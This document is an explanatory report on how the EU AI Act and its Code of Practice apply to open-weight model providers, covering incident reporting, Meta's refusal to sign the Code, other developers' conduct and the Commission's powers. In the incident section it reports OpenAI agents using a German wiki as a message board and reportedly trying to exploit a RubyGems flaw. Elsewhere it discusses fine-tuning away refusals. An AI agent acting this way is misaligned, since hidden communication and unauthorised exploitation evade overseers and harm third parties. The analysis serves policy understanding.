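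The person who altered the copy has no duty to report, because a small fine-tune doesn't make someone a provider. The hospital knows most about the harm but has no obvious way to complain about the provider. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the AI Office's general complaints tool doesn't cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55. Companies that build AI systems on the model can use a separate channel for complaints about those duties, and people professionally connected to a provider can use the whistleblower tool.

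The provider's reports must cover nine items, the first seven of them in the initial report.

| Item | What the provider could write about the hospital attack |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | Dates from the hospital or the press |
| 2. Harm and victims | What the hospital has made public |
| 3. Chain of events | The parts that investigators share |
| 4. Model involved | Its own model, in an altered form |
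| 5. Material showing the model's involvement | The recovered files |
| 6. The provider's response | A full answer |
| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | A full answer |
| 8. Root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs | Mostly blank, unless the attackers' logs survive |
| 9. Related patterns, such as near misses | Only what it found in public sources or user reports |

A provider only has to report to the best of its knowledge and note what is missing, so a report with large gaps can still comply. The gap in item 8 matters most because, without the attackers' prompts and the model's answers, nobody can tell whether the model found a way in that the attackers would have missed or only saved them a few hours. The provider can test whether the recovered copy can carry out a similar attack, but that wouldn't show what the model did in this one.

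This example is also rather favourable to the provider, because the investigators recovered the altered copy. A lightly fine-tuned model's weights usually remain close enough to the original for the developer to recognise them. If the group had wiped its server, the provider might never have become aware that its model was involved, and no deadline would have started, which is probably the more common outcome.

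The attackers might also have used several models. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise the draft guidance on high-risk systems for assuming that a single system causes each incident. The Code handles this better because it also covers indirect involvement, but each provider would still have to find out what part its own model played.

The provider has limited options for correction. It can ask the repository to remove the altered copy, help other hospitals recognise similar attacks, and tell the software's maker about the flaw the group exploited. It can also release a version with stronger safeguards, but that won't stop the group from using the altered copy. The most useful correction may be to later releases. If the incident suggests that the model's risks aren't acceptable, the provider must review its Framework, and it might decide to keep its next model closed.

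Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the provider has adopted measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A provider that does this by day 90 must submit its final report by day 150, even if the group still has a working copy. This is reasonable, because updates every four weeks for as long as any copy survived would go on indefinitely and soon contain nothing new. But it lets a provider declare an incident resolved after doing very little, so the AI Office needs to check the measures.

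### The reports filed so far

No report of a serious incident involving an open-weight model appears to have become public by autumn 2026. The publicly known cases involve companies' own testing and agents. On 31 July 2026, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about hacking incidents before making the incidents public, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*.

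On 7 September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI but declined to say when it had arrived. The report was probably about the Hugging Face breach. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* (18 September) says that OpenAI reported that breach but not the incident in which its agents used a German wiki as a message board. The news agency EFE, in Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*, linked the report to the wiki incident instead. The Commission doesn't appear to have published the Hugging Face report.

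A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI also filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that it couldn't confirm this, and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, and notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to count.

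Outside researchers revealed both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents. On the wiki, they counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July. OpenAI had its own records to check against their findings, but an open-weight provider in the same position would have little besides the researchers' account.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends several changes to the EU and US rules, including mandatory reporting of near misses, more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions, rules on which data developers must preserve, and independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents. Preserving data would do little for open-weight models, because the provider never has the most important logs. Independent investigations, which the EU rules don't require, could help more. In the hospital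 case, an investigator with access to both the attackers' server and the provider's staff might be able to fill in item 8.

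## Why did Meta refuse to sign the Code of Practice, and what followed?

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, eight days after the Code came out. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". His reasons were that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

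Kaplan didn't name any of these measures. The investor site TipRanks has a fuller text of his post, which adds only that 44 large European businesses had signed a letter that month asking the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on the Act. Kaplan wrote that Meta shared their concern and that the overreach would slow down the most advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them.

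The letter supports Meta's refusal less than Kaplan implied, because a company can want the law delayed without thinking the Code exceeds its requirements. Mistral was among the companies that asked for a two-year delay, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, but it still signed the Code. The Commission declined to delay the Act.

Meta had criticised the Code while experts were still drafting it. In February 2025, Kaplan called its demands unworkable and technically unfeasible. His July post doesn't mention open weights, but Meta had defended open models in earlier statements about EU regulation. In an August 2024 article, Mark Zuckerberg and Spotify's Daniel Ek argued that regulating theoretical harms from open-source AI in advance would stifle innovation. That September, Meta and other companies warned in an open letter that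 Europe could miss out on open and multimodal models, though their main practical complaint was about the use of Europeans' data for training.

None of these statements explains which Article 55 duties an open-weight developer could not meet, and Meta doesn't appear to have published such an argument about the final Code. It could have made a reasonable argument about the Code's requirement that safeguards withstand fine-tuning.

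### Who signed

On 1 August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Anthropic signed too. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including all eight of these companies.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which has by far the most demanding measures. According to Outlook Business, it considered the rules in the two lighter chapters, on transparency and copyright, harmful. Meta could have signed only those two chapters, but it rejected all three.

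Meta's refusal to sign was unusual among large developers, but some that signed the full code also had doubts. When Google announced that it would sign, it warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could harm the development of AI in Europe.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that an American company could decline, though it had to expect closer scrutiny.

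### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

The table compares some of the Code's measures with the text of the Act.

| Measure in the Code | Closest provision in the Act | Does the Act require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent external evaluators test the model | Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing | No, but it permits external testing |
| The provider publishes a summary of its Framework and Model Reports where necessary | Article 53 requires a public summary of training content only | No, the Act is silent |
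| Web crawlers obey machine-readable copyright opt-outs | Article 53 requires a policy to identify and respect opt-outs | Yes |
| Web crawlers don't get around paywalls | Article 53 requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law | Yes, in substance |
| The provider reduces the risk of infringing output | The same general duty | Unclear, since the Act doesn't mention output |
| The provider names a contact and handles complaints from rights holders | None | No, the Act is silent |

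Kaplan's claim is strongest on external evaluation, which the Code requires by default. Recital 114 lets providers choose internal or independent external testing, and the Act's list of required technical documentation also refers to "internal and/or external" adversarial testing. Parliament's 2023 text would have required providers to involve independent experts, but the final articles don't.

Article 55 requires testing with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". A defender of the Code could reply that state-of-the-art testing now includes outside evaluators. This is a good argument for using them, but a fairly weak argument that the Act already requires them, because protocols and tools concern how a provider tests its model rather than who does the testing.

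The Act also doesn't require providers to publish anything about their safety tests, and the authorities must keep the technical documentation confidential. But the Code's addition is modest, because signatories need to publish only summaries without commercial secrets, and models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are exempt.

According to the French law firm UGGC Avocats, the main copyright measures include respecting opt-outs, collecting only material that is free to use, and preventing infringing output. The first two mostly restate existing law. The 2019 copyright directive's exception for text and data mining covers only works the miner can lawfully access, so a company that bypasses a paywall already can't rely on it.

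The measure on output goes further, although a court might decide that a copyright compliance policy must cover output as well as training. The Code makes one concession to open models here. A provider normally has to forbid infringing uses in its terms, but a warning in the documentation is enough for a model under a free and open-source licence.

So Kaplan was right that the Code contains measures the Act doesn't require. "Far beyond" seems an exaggeration for the copyright and publication measures, but it is more defensible for external evaluation, which can take a company several weeks before each major release.

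His complaint about legal uncertainty is less convincing. The Code uses vague terms such as "adequate" and "acceptable", but Article 55 is much vaguer. It requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks without describing how, so a provider that refuses the Code has to work that out for itself.

### The Commission's response

The Commission doesn't appear to have answered Kaplan's claim measure by measure. When the Code came out, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said that "AI stakeholders" had co-designed it and that it was "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Her statement came a week before Meta's refusal, and it doesn't address whether the Code exceeds the Act, because industry could have helped to write a measure that does.

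The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the Code was an adequate tool for showing compliance. This means a provider that follows the whole Code should meet its duties, not that it must follow every measure to do so. A company could therefore agree with the Commission that the Code is adequate and with Kaplan that parts of it go further than the law.

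The experts who drafted the Code don't appear to have replied to Kaplan publicly.

### What refusing changes in law

Refusing to sign changed how Meta shows the AI Office that it has met its duties under the Act, but not the duties themselves.

The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. A provider that refuses to sign must report the measures it has taken and explain how they ensure compliance. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its measures with those in the Code. The provider may also receive more requests for information and for access so that the AI Office can evaluate its models. The Commission says this is because it will know less about how such a company works.

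Suppose Meta released a systemic-risk model after only its own staff had tested it for biological risks. In its gap analysis, Meta would have to note that the Code calls for outside evaluators and explain why its internal tests satisfied Article 55. The AI Office could accept the explanation, ask for the test results or do its own examination of the model. If the weights were public, the Office could download them without asking Meta, but it would still need Meta's help to obtain unpublished versions or details of the training.

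Meta refused to sign the Code, yet the Commission still expects the company to measure itself against it. This gives some substance to the worry that a voluntary code can become compulsory in practice. However, the Commission can't fine Meta without showing a breach of the Act itself, and Meta could argue in court that Article 55 doesn't require outside evaluators.

Keeping that argument open is probably the main legal benefit of refusing. That benefit is modest, because a signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time. Meta could have signed and left later if a measure proved unworkable, though a public withdrawal might have been embarrassing.

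Refusing to sign could also lead to a larger fine. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission must consider a provider's commitments under a code of practice when it sets the amount. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect smaller fines as well as less scrutiny.

### How Meta's own framework compares

Meta already had its own rules for dangerous models when it refused to sign the Code. Its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta called it a first version that it expected to update. Under the framework, Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe in one of these areas, and would not release one that brought a catastrophe significantly closer, unless it could reduce the risk.

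The word "uniquely" matters for open weights because Meta's model would not uniquely enable a harm that people could already cause with another company's model. The AI Office discourages signatories from this kind of marginal-risk reasoning.

In April 2026, Meta replaced this document with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The new version adds loss of control to the risks Meta assesses and introduces public Safety & Preparedness Reports.

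| Point of comparison | The Code | Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control |
| Other risks | The provider must look for them | Outside the three catastrophic domains |
| Open and closed releases | One process, which must consider how the provider releases the model | The same standards for both |
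| Who sets the thresholds | The provider, which must justify them to the AI Office | Meta |
| Reporting | A full report to the AI Office and, where necessary, a public summary | A public report |

The two documents are fairly similar on the most severe risks. Meta also now publishes its safety findings voluntarily, which makes it less likely that published summaries were a serious obstacle to signing. It may still prefer to decide for itself what to disclose.

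The most important gap is harmful manipulation, which Meta does not include among its three domains of catastrophic risk. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* discusses the model's wider behaviour separately, as something outside the framework. Since Meta runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, the AI Office would probably want a good explanation of why manipulation needs less attention than the other risks.

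The same report concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable for one use, the model's deployment in Meta AI, the company's assistant. That conclusion doesn't automatically apply to published weights.

### From Llama to Muse

Meta has changed its approach to open weights considerably since it refused the Code, as the table of its main releases shows.

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Published |
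| April 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth | Announced but never released |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Published under Apache 2.0 |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided at launch |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Published under Meta's own licence |

Behemoth was still in training when Meta announced it. Meta said that the data for the Llama 4 models came to more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion, the usual formula gives:

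6 × (288 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about five times the systemic-risk threshold, so the Article 55 duties would have applied to Meta whether or not it published the weights. In May 2025, the press reported that Meta had delayed the model because its engineers doubted it improved enough on earlier ones.

The timing also makes EU law an unlikely explanation. If Meta had released Behemoth in the EU before 2 August 2025, it would have had two more years to comply. A company worried mainly about the Act would have had a reason to release the model before that date, at least if the model was ready.

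On 30 July 2025, twelve days after Kaplan's post, Zuckerberg published a letter about Meta's plans for "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people. He wrote that, for safety reasons, the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Meta had recently reorganised its AI work under Alexandr Wang, its new chief AI officer.

Wang's team released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept the weights closed. *Life After Llama* records that Meta also didn't disclose the model's parameter count, architecture or training data. Outsiders could estimate the compute for most Llama models within minutes, but they can't do so for Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, but that doesn't show how much compute Meta used for Muse Spark.

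Meta returned to open weights that August with Muse Glimmer, which it distilled from a larger Muse model. In early September, Meta still planned to publish Muse Spark 1.2 but hadn't decided about the more capable 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a much larger open release, apparently the promised version of Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. With that many active parameters, pre-training alone would cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold after about 40 trillion tokens. The announcement gives neither the training compute nor the number of tokens. Since Meta already had more than 30 trillion tokens for Llama 4, and reinforcement learning also counts towards total compute, the model could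 be on either side of the threshold.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because it was publishing the weights. Meta said the model had "strong safeguards" and met the release thresholds of its Superintelligence Scaling Framework, the latest name for its safety rules. The best evidence for these claims would be a worst-case test like the one OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Meta didn't mention such a test in its announcement, and said the full evaluation report would be "available soon".

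If the model is above the threshold, Meta must meet the Article 55 obligations, but it isn't bound by the Code's deadline for sending the AI Office a Model Report.

### Did EU law influence these choices?

Meta gave its clearest explanation with Muse Spark Open. Wang said the company would generally not open-source its most powerful models because of "both safety and capabilities" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). He didn't mention the EU. "Capabilities" could refer to what people might do with the model or to Meta's lead over competitors.

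Constantin observes that this policy matches the AI Act's open-source exemption, which excludes models with systemic risk. But the exemption doesn't explain Meta's choices very well, because keeping a frontier model closed doesn't reduce the company's formal duties.

Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify for the exemption either, even if it is below the threshold. Its licence has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free, which suggests others have to pay or ask for permission. If Meta had wanted the exemption, it could have used Apache 2.0, as it did for Muse Glimmer, which probably qualifies.

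EU law could still have had an indirect influence, because a provider can meet Article 55 more easily if it keeps control of a dangerous model. This gives Meta a reason to keep Muse Wonder closed, but so do the risk of misuse and the revenue from selling access. Meta had started charging outside developers for access to Muse Spark 1.1 before it published Spark's weights.

Meta's public arguments about open models have lately concerned the United States and China more than Europe. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Meta released Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg published a long essay criticising American restrictions for helping foreign labs. In September, Zuckerberg said it was quite dangerous for companies to train more advanced models and not release them. The policy Wang stated five weeks later is hard to reconcile with that remark.

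There is better evidence that EU rules affect where Meta offers its finished products. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) lists Muse among several AI products that had launched in the United States but largely not in the EU. It attributes the delays to Europe's strict technology laws, which cover data protection and interoperability as well as AI. It doesn't isolate the effect of the AI Act or of its duties for systemic-risk models.

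*Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that the preview of Meta's paid developer service was also open only to users in the United States. This is weak evidence that EU law was the reason, because the preview excluded every other country too.

### Has Meta signed since?

Meta doesn't appear to have signed the Code by late October 2026. It was missing from the Commission's list of signatories in September, and TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* still described it as having refused.

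In July 2026, Meta signed a different code under the AI Act, on the transparency of AI-generated content. It covers ways to identify images, video and other material made with AI, which Meta had been labelling since 2024. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, says signing reflects Meta's commitment to giving people tools to identify such content. Signing does not change Meta's duties as a provider of general-purpose models, but it shows that the company does not reject every voluntary EU code.

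Meta's refusal to sign the general-purpose Code has therefore had no publicly known legal consequences so far. Mondaq reports that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests to developers of some of the most advanced models in August 2026, but it isn't publicly known whether Meta received one.

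## What have other developers of large open-weight models done?

Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code of Practice. In September 2026, the European Commission's list of signatories didn't include five Chinese companies that publish large open-weight models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and Xiaomi.

The table compares the seven companies. "Not established" means that the point is open, not that the company has done nothing.

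| Developer | Signed the Code? | Public safety framework? | EU representative | Training compute | Published tests with safeguards removed? | Does the licence exclude the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Yes | None by June 2026 | Not needed, based in Paris | Number of chips only | Partly, for Large 4 | No, for Large 3 |
| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | Yes | Yes | Probably not needed for gpt-oss | Chip-hours | Yes | No |
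| DeepSeek | No | None by June 2026 | Not established | Can be calculated for V3 | None for V4 | No, for R1 |
| Moonshot AI | No | Not established | Not established | Can be calculated for Kimi K2.5 | Not established | No, for Kimi K2 |
| Z.ai | No | None by June 2026 | Not established | Can be calculated for GLM-5 | None for GLM-5 | No, for GLM-5 |
| Alibaba | No | None by June 2026 | Not established | Can be calculated for Qwen3 | None for Qwen 3.5 Max | No, for Qwen3 |
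| Xiaomi | No | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

OpenAI published a model card with its gpt-oss test results. It is unclear whether any of the other six companies has published a summary of a Model Report.

Few of these gaps would prove a breach of the AI Act, because the Act doesn't require providers to publish their training compute or safety tests.

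### Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026, letting customers use the model through its servers. It released the weights on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), meeting the end-of-month deadline in its own announcement. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) had given the release date as 27 October.

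Mistral used the three weeks for more reinforcement learning, which raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, from 28% to 41%. The company also had outsiders look for dangerous behaviour. Mistral said cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities would test the model with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities".

This resembles the staged release that the Code suggests, and it gave outsiders a less restricted version than ordinary customers had. But testing a model with reduced moderation is weaker than testing it with the refusals trained away, which anyone can now do. There were also only 17 working days between the preview and the release, slightly fewer than the 20 the Code suggests for most evaluations, though some testers may have started earlier. Mistral was still training the model during that time, so the tests would apply fully to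 the published weights only if the testers also received the later version.

Mistral published a refusal rate of 96.6% on malicious cyber requests alongside its model's weights, the highest rate it had measured among open models. Kimi K3 refused 94% of the requests and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%. These figures are of little help in judging what someone could do with a copy that no longer refuses.

That matters more for Large 4 than for most open models because it is unusually good at cybersecurity. In the preview, it solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from security competitions. Mistral also advertised that the model would reproduce real software vulnerabilities, a task that several leading closed models refuse. Defenders need to do this to confirm that a flaw is real, but attackers can use the same skill.

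If Large 4 is a systemic-risk model, Mistral has to show in a Model Report why this risk is acceptable. It isn't clear whether Mistral has written one, because it hasn't said how much compute it used. It did disclose that it trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Each can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. At half that speed, they would reach the systemic-risk threshold in:

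10^25 ÷ (3,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 2.1 × 10^6 seconds, or about 24 days

At a quarter of peak speed, training would reach the threshold in about 49 days. Large training runs often last two or three months, so Large 4 may well be above it.

In that case, Mistral probably had to finish its risk assessment before 6 October, because the preview had already placed the model on the EU market. It would then have had to reassess the model before publishing the weights.

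### Mistral's wider record

Mistral promised to publish a safety framework long before it signed the Code. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it joined other companies in making the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which called for such frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral as having made the commitment but not published a framework. Twelve companies, including OpenAI, had published theirs by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

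Mistral still had no public framework in June 2026, when evidence collection for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ended. The index ranked Mistral last of nine companies. It found no published tests of Large 3 for biological or cyber risks, and it says that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the dangers of advanced AI.

The ranking doesn't measure compliance with the Act. It covers subjects outside Article 55, such as military use and whistleblowing, and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey. Mistral may have given the AI Office a Framework without publishing it. But it broke its voluntary promise, which makes it harder to trust the quality of any unpublished safety work.

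Mistral also has the basic duties for Large 3, which it released in December 2025. It offers customers technical documentation through its "AI Governance Hub". But Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company's help pages: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." This general policy doesn't fit well with the Act, which requires a summary of training data, although Mistral could publish that summary and still decline to answer further questions.

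In August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that detects unsafe content, much like Meta's Llama Guard.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, three days after the duties for new models took effect. It used the Apache 2.0 licence, with no restriction on use in Europe.

gpt-oss is the best-documented release in the comparison because of OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study. METR reviewed the study's methods and published its recommendations that October, together with OpenAI's response. The release shows that a rich company can do this kind of testing before publishing weights, but it isn't evidence that EU law caused the testing, since the Article 55 duties probably didn't apply to gpt-oss.

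OpenAI did the testing under its own policy, which it can change. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised OpenAI's framework for letting the company's leaders overrule the internal safety group and for leaving room to adjust requirements in response to competitors. Article 55 would at least prevent OpenAI from dropping its tests altogether for a future open-weight model above the threshold.

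### The Chinese developers

The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, and no published evaluations of biological risk for DeepSeek V4, GLM-5 or Qwen 3.5 Max. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software, but it presented the score as an achievement rather than as part of a risk assessment.

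These findings may be incomplete, because only Z.ai among the three companies answered the institute's survey, and the others may have done tests they didn't publish. Alibaba has usually kept its Max models closed, so the finding about Qwen 3.5 Max may not apply to its open releases. The reviewers credited Z.ai with some preparation for incidents and Alibaba with being more transparent than its peers about its models' undesirable tendencies.

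Chinese law gives these companies little reason to publish such tests. Shenzhen requires a risk assessment before high-risk AI is used, but its regulation doesn't apply to the three companies' models, according to the Future of Life Institute. A draft standard in Shanghai mentions biological weapons and self-replication among the possible dangers, but it only requires evaluating whether models can help with cyberattacks.

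Chinese developers disclose more about training than Mistral does. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have all published parameter and token counts for major models, so anyone can estimate the training compute. A European regulator can therefore tell more easily whether Z.ai's GLM-5 exceeds the compute threshold than whether Mistral Large 4 does.

None of the four models for which the table gives pre-training compute exceeded the Act's systemic-risk compute threshold in pre-training. Their developers may not need an EU representative either, if the licences qualify for the open-source exemption. DeepSeek R1 and GLM-5 use the MIT licence, and Qwen3 uses Apache 2.0. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 adds a requirement that very large commercial products display the model's name, which is probably acceptable because it is a form of credit.

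### Have the rules kept open models out of Europe?

There is little sign of this so far. Mistral published Large 4 almost three months after the Commission's enforcement powers began, and the licences in the table let Europeans use the models on the same terms as everyone else. Where a model has been missing or late, there is usually a better explanation than the systemic-risk duties.

Data protection law has had a clearer effect, but on apps rather than weights. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app in Germany because DeepSeek was sending users' data to China. Neither action stopped anyone from downloading DeepSeek's weights, and a firm that runs the model on its own machines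 doesn't have to send DeepSeek any data.

Tencent, another Chinese company, does exclude the EU in its licences for several Hunyuan models, along with the United Kingdom and South Korea. The British exclusion can't be due to the AI Act, so Tencent was probably worried about data protection or foreign regulation more generally. Meta's refusal to license some Llama models to European companies is similarly hard to attribute to the AI Act.

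Commercial reasons explain much of the rest. Alibaba can charge for access to a closed Max model, and Mistral kept its first Large model closed in February 2024, before any of the Act's duties applied. During the three-week wait for Large 4's weights, customers who wanted the model had to use Mistral's service, and the company had time to improve and test the model. The Code may have encouraged the testing, but Mistral presented it in its announcement as part of the product launch.

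The evidence can't rule out less visible effects. A developer that decides not to publish a model because of the Act doesn't have to say so. The rules could also change what companies do before a release without changing its date, which would be closer to the purpose of Article 55 than keeping models out of Europe.

### How soon will the duties reach more open models?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Since most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed, this is also a rough estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag for open-weight models from any country at about three months.

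Benchmarks can make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is. Mistral Large 4 ranked among the top five models on one cybersecurity index, partly because some stronger closed models refused to do one of the index's tests. Mistral reports that in blind coding comparisons, reviewers preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 on 64% of prompts but preferred Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78%.

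An open model that is always seven months behind the most advanced models may never enter the systemic-risk class if classification depends on matching them. But a model can also enter the class by crossing the compute threshold, which stays at 10^25 FLOP unless the Commission changes it. Open models will cross that threshold as their developers use more compute, even if they remain seven months behind.

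Leading Chinese models could start crossing the threshold in autumn 2026 if their pre-training compute keeps growing at its recent pace. GLM-5, from early 2026, used about twice as much as DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024. This is a rough projection from two models by different companies, and heavy use of reinforcement learning could bring the date forward.

The gap also gives a rough idea of when dangerous abilities will become available to download. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's closed model Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws in spring 2026 and wrote working attacks for them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. If open models are seven months behind, they would reach similar abilities around the end of 2026, though the gap is an average across many tests and may not hold for one skill.

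### Who bears the burden?

One view is that the rules are most burdensome for European open developers. Mistral can't leave its home market, and the AI Office can easily reach its staff and assets. A Chinese competitor with no office in Europe could ignore a request for information while European companies continued to download its models. Some of the costs Article 55 imposes, such as outside evaluation, also don't shrink with a company's size, so OpenAI can bear them much more easily than Mistral. Mistral evidently expected some burden, since it joined the call for a two-year delay.

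But the visible burden on Mistral has been small. It published its largest model three weeks after the preview, and most of its safety disclosures take up only a few paragraphs of an announcement. Some of the paperwork may also help sales. Mistral advertises Large 4's "clear lineage from inception to release" to organisations that want control over their AI, and banks and governments are likely to ask for documentation regardless of what the Act requires.

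The other view is that the rules have barely affected any developer. OpenAI tested gpt-oss under its own policy, the Chinese developers haven't signed the Code, and most of the large open models with outside estimates of their compute are below the threshold. This view fits the public record better, at least for the systemic-risk duties. However, most of that record predates enforcement, and providers' reports to the AI Office are largely confidential.

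The first view could still prove right as more models cross the threshold. If the AI Office examined Mistral closely but couldn't get answers from the Chinese developers of equally capable models, the same duties would in practice burden the European company far more.

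## What can the Commission do, and what has it done since August 2026?

The AI Act lets the European Commission request information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, require changes or a withdrawal, and impose fines. The AI Office carries out most of these tasks. On its help site, the Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if dialogue is not sufficient. By early December 2026, it appeared to have used only its power to request information.

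| Power | Closed model | Open-weight model after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Provider must answer | Provider must answer |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | AI Office needs access from the provider | AI Office can download the weights |
| Require mitigation (Article 93) | Provider can change the model for everyone | Changes reach only new versions and the provider's own service |
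| Restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 93) | Provider can shut off access in the EU | Provider can delete its upload, but copies remain |
| Fine the provider (Article 101) | Possible | Possible |

### Requests for information

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer may reply on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for the answer.

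This power works as well for open-weight models as for closed ones, because it concerns what the provider knows. For Mistral Large 4, for example, the number of training tokens would be strong evidence of whether the model is above the systemic-risk threshold.

The Commission may find it harder to get information from a provider outside the EU. If the provider's model poses systemic risk, the provider must have a representative in the EU, who must also supply the information. A provider that relies on the open-source exemption doesn't need a representative, but the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and the Commission may be asking for information to check whether the model is one of them.

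The AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq explains that under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, companies don't have to answer a simple request. Article 91, however, makes no exception for simple requests and obliges the provider to reply. In practice, the Commission would probably ask a second time before fining a provider for not replying, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes.

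### Evaluations and expert alerts

The AI Office can evaluate a model if the provider's information isn't enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate the systemic risks of a model in the upper tier. It must consult the AI Board first. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can also appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an online interface or other technical means.

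If a model's weights are public, the AI Office can start testing it without the provider's help. It can also fine-tune the model as an attacker would, which ordinary online access rarely allows. But it needs machines with enough memory. At two bytes per parameter, Muse Spark Open's 816 billion parameters take up about 1.6 terabytes, so just loading them would require at least 21 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. In September 2026, the Commission said it was building its own secure test environments for the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing a report by the German technology site Heise.

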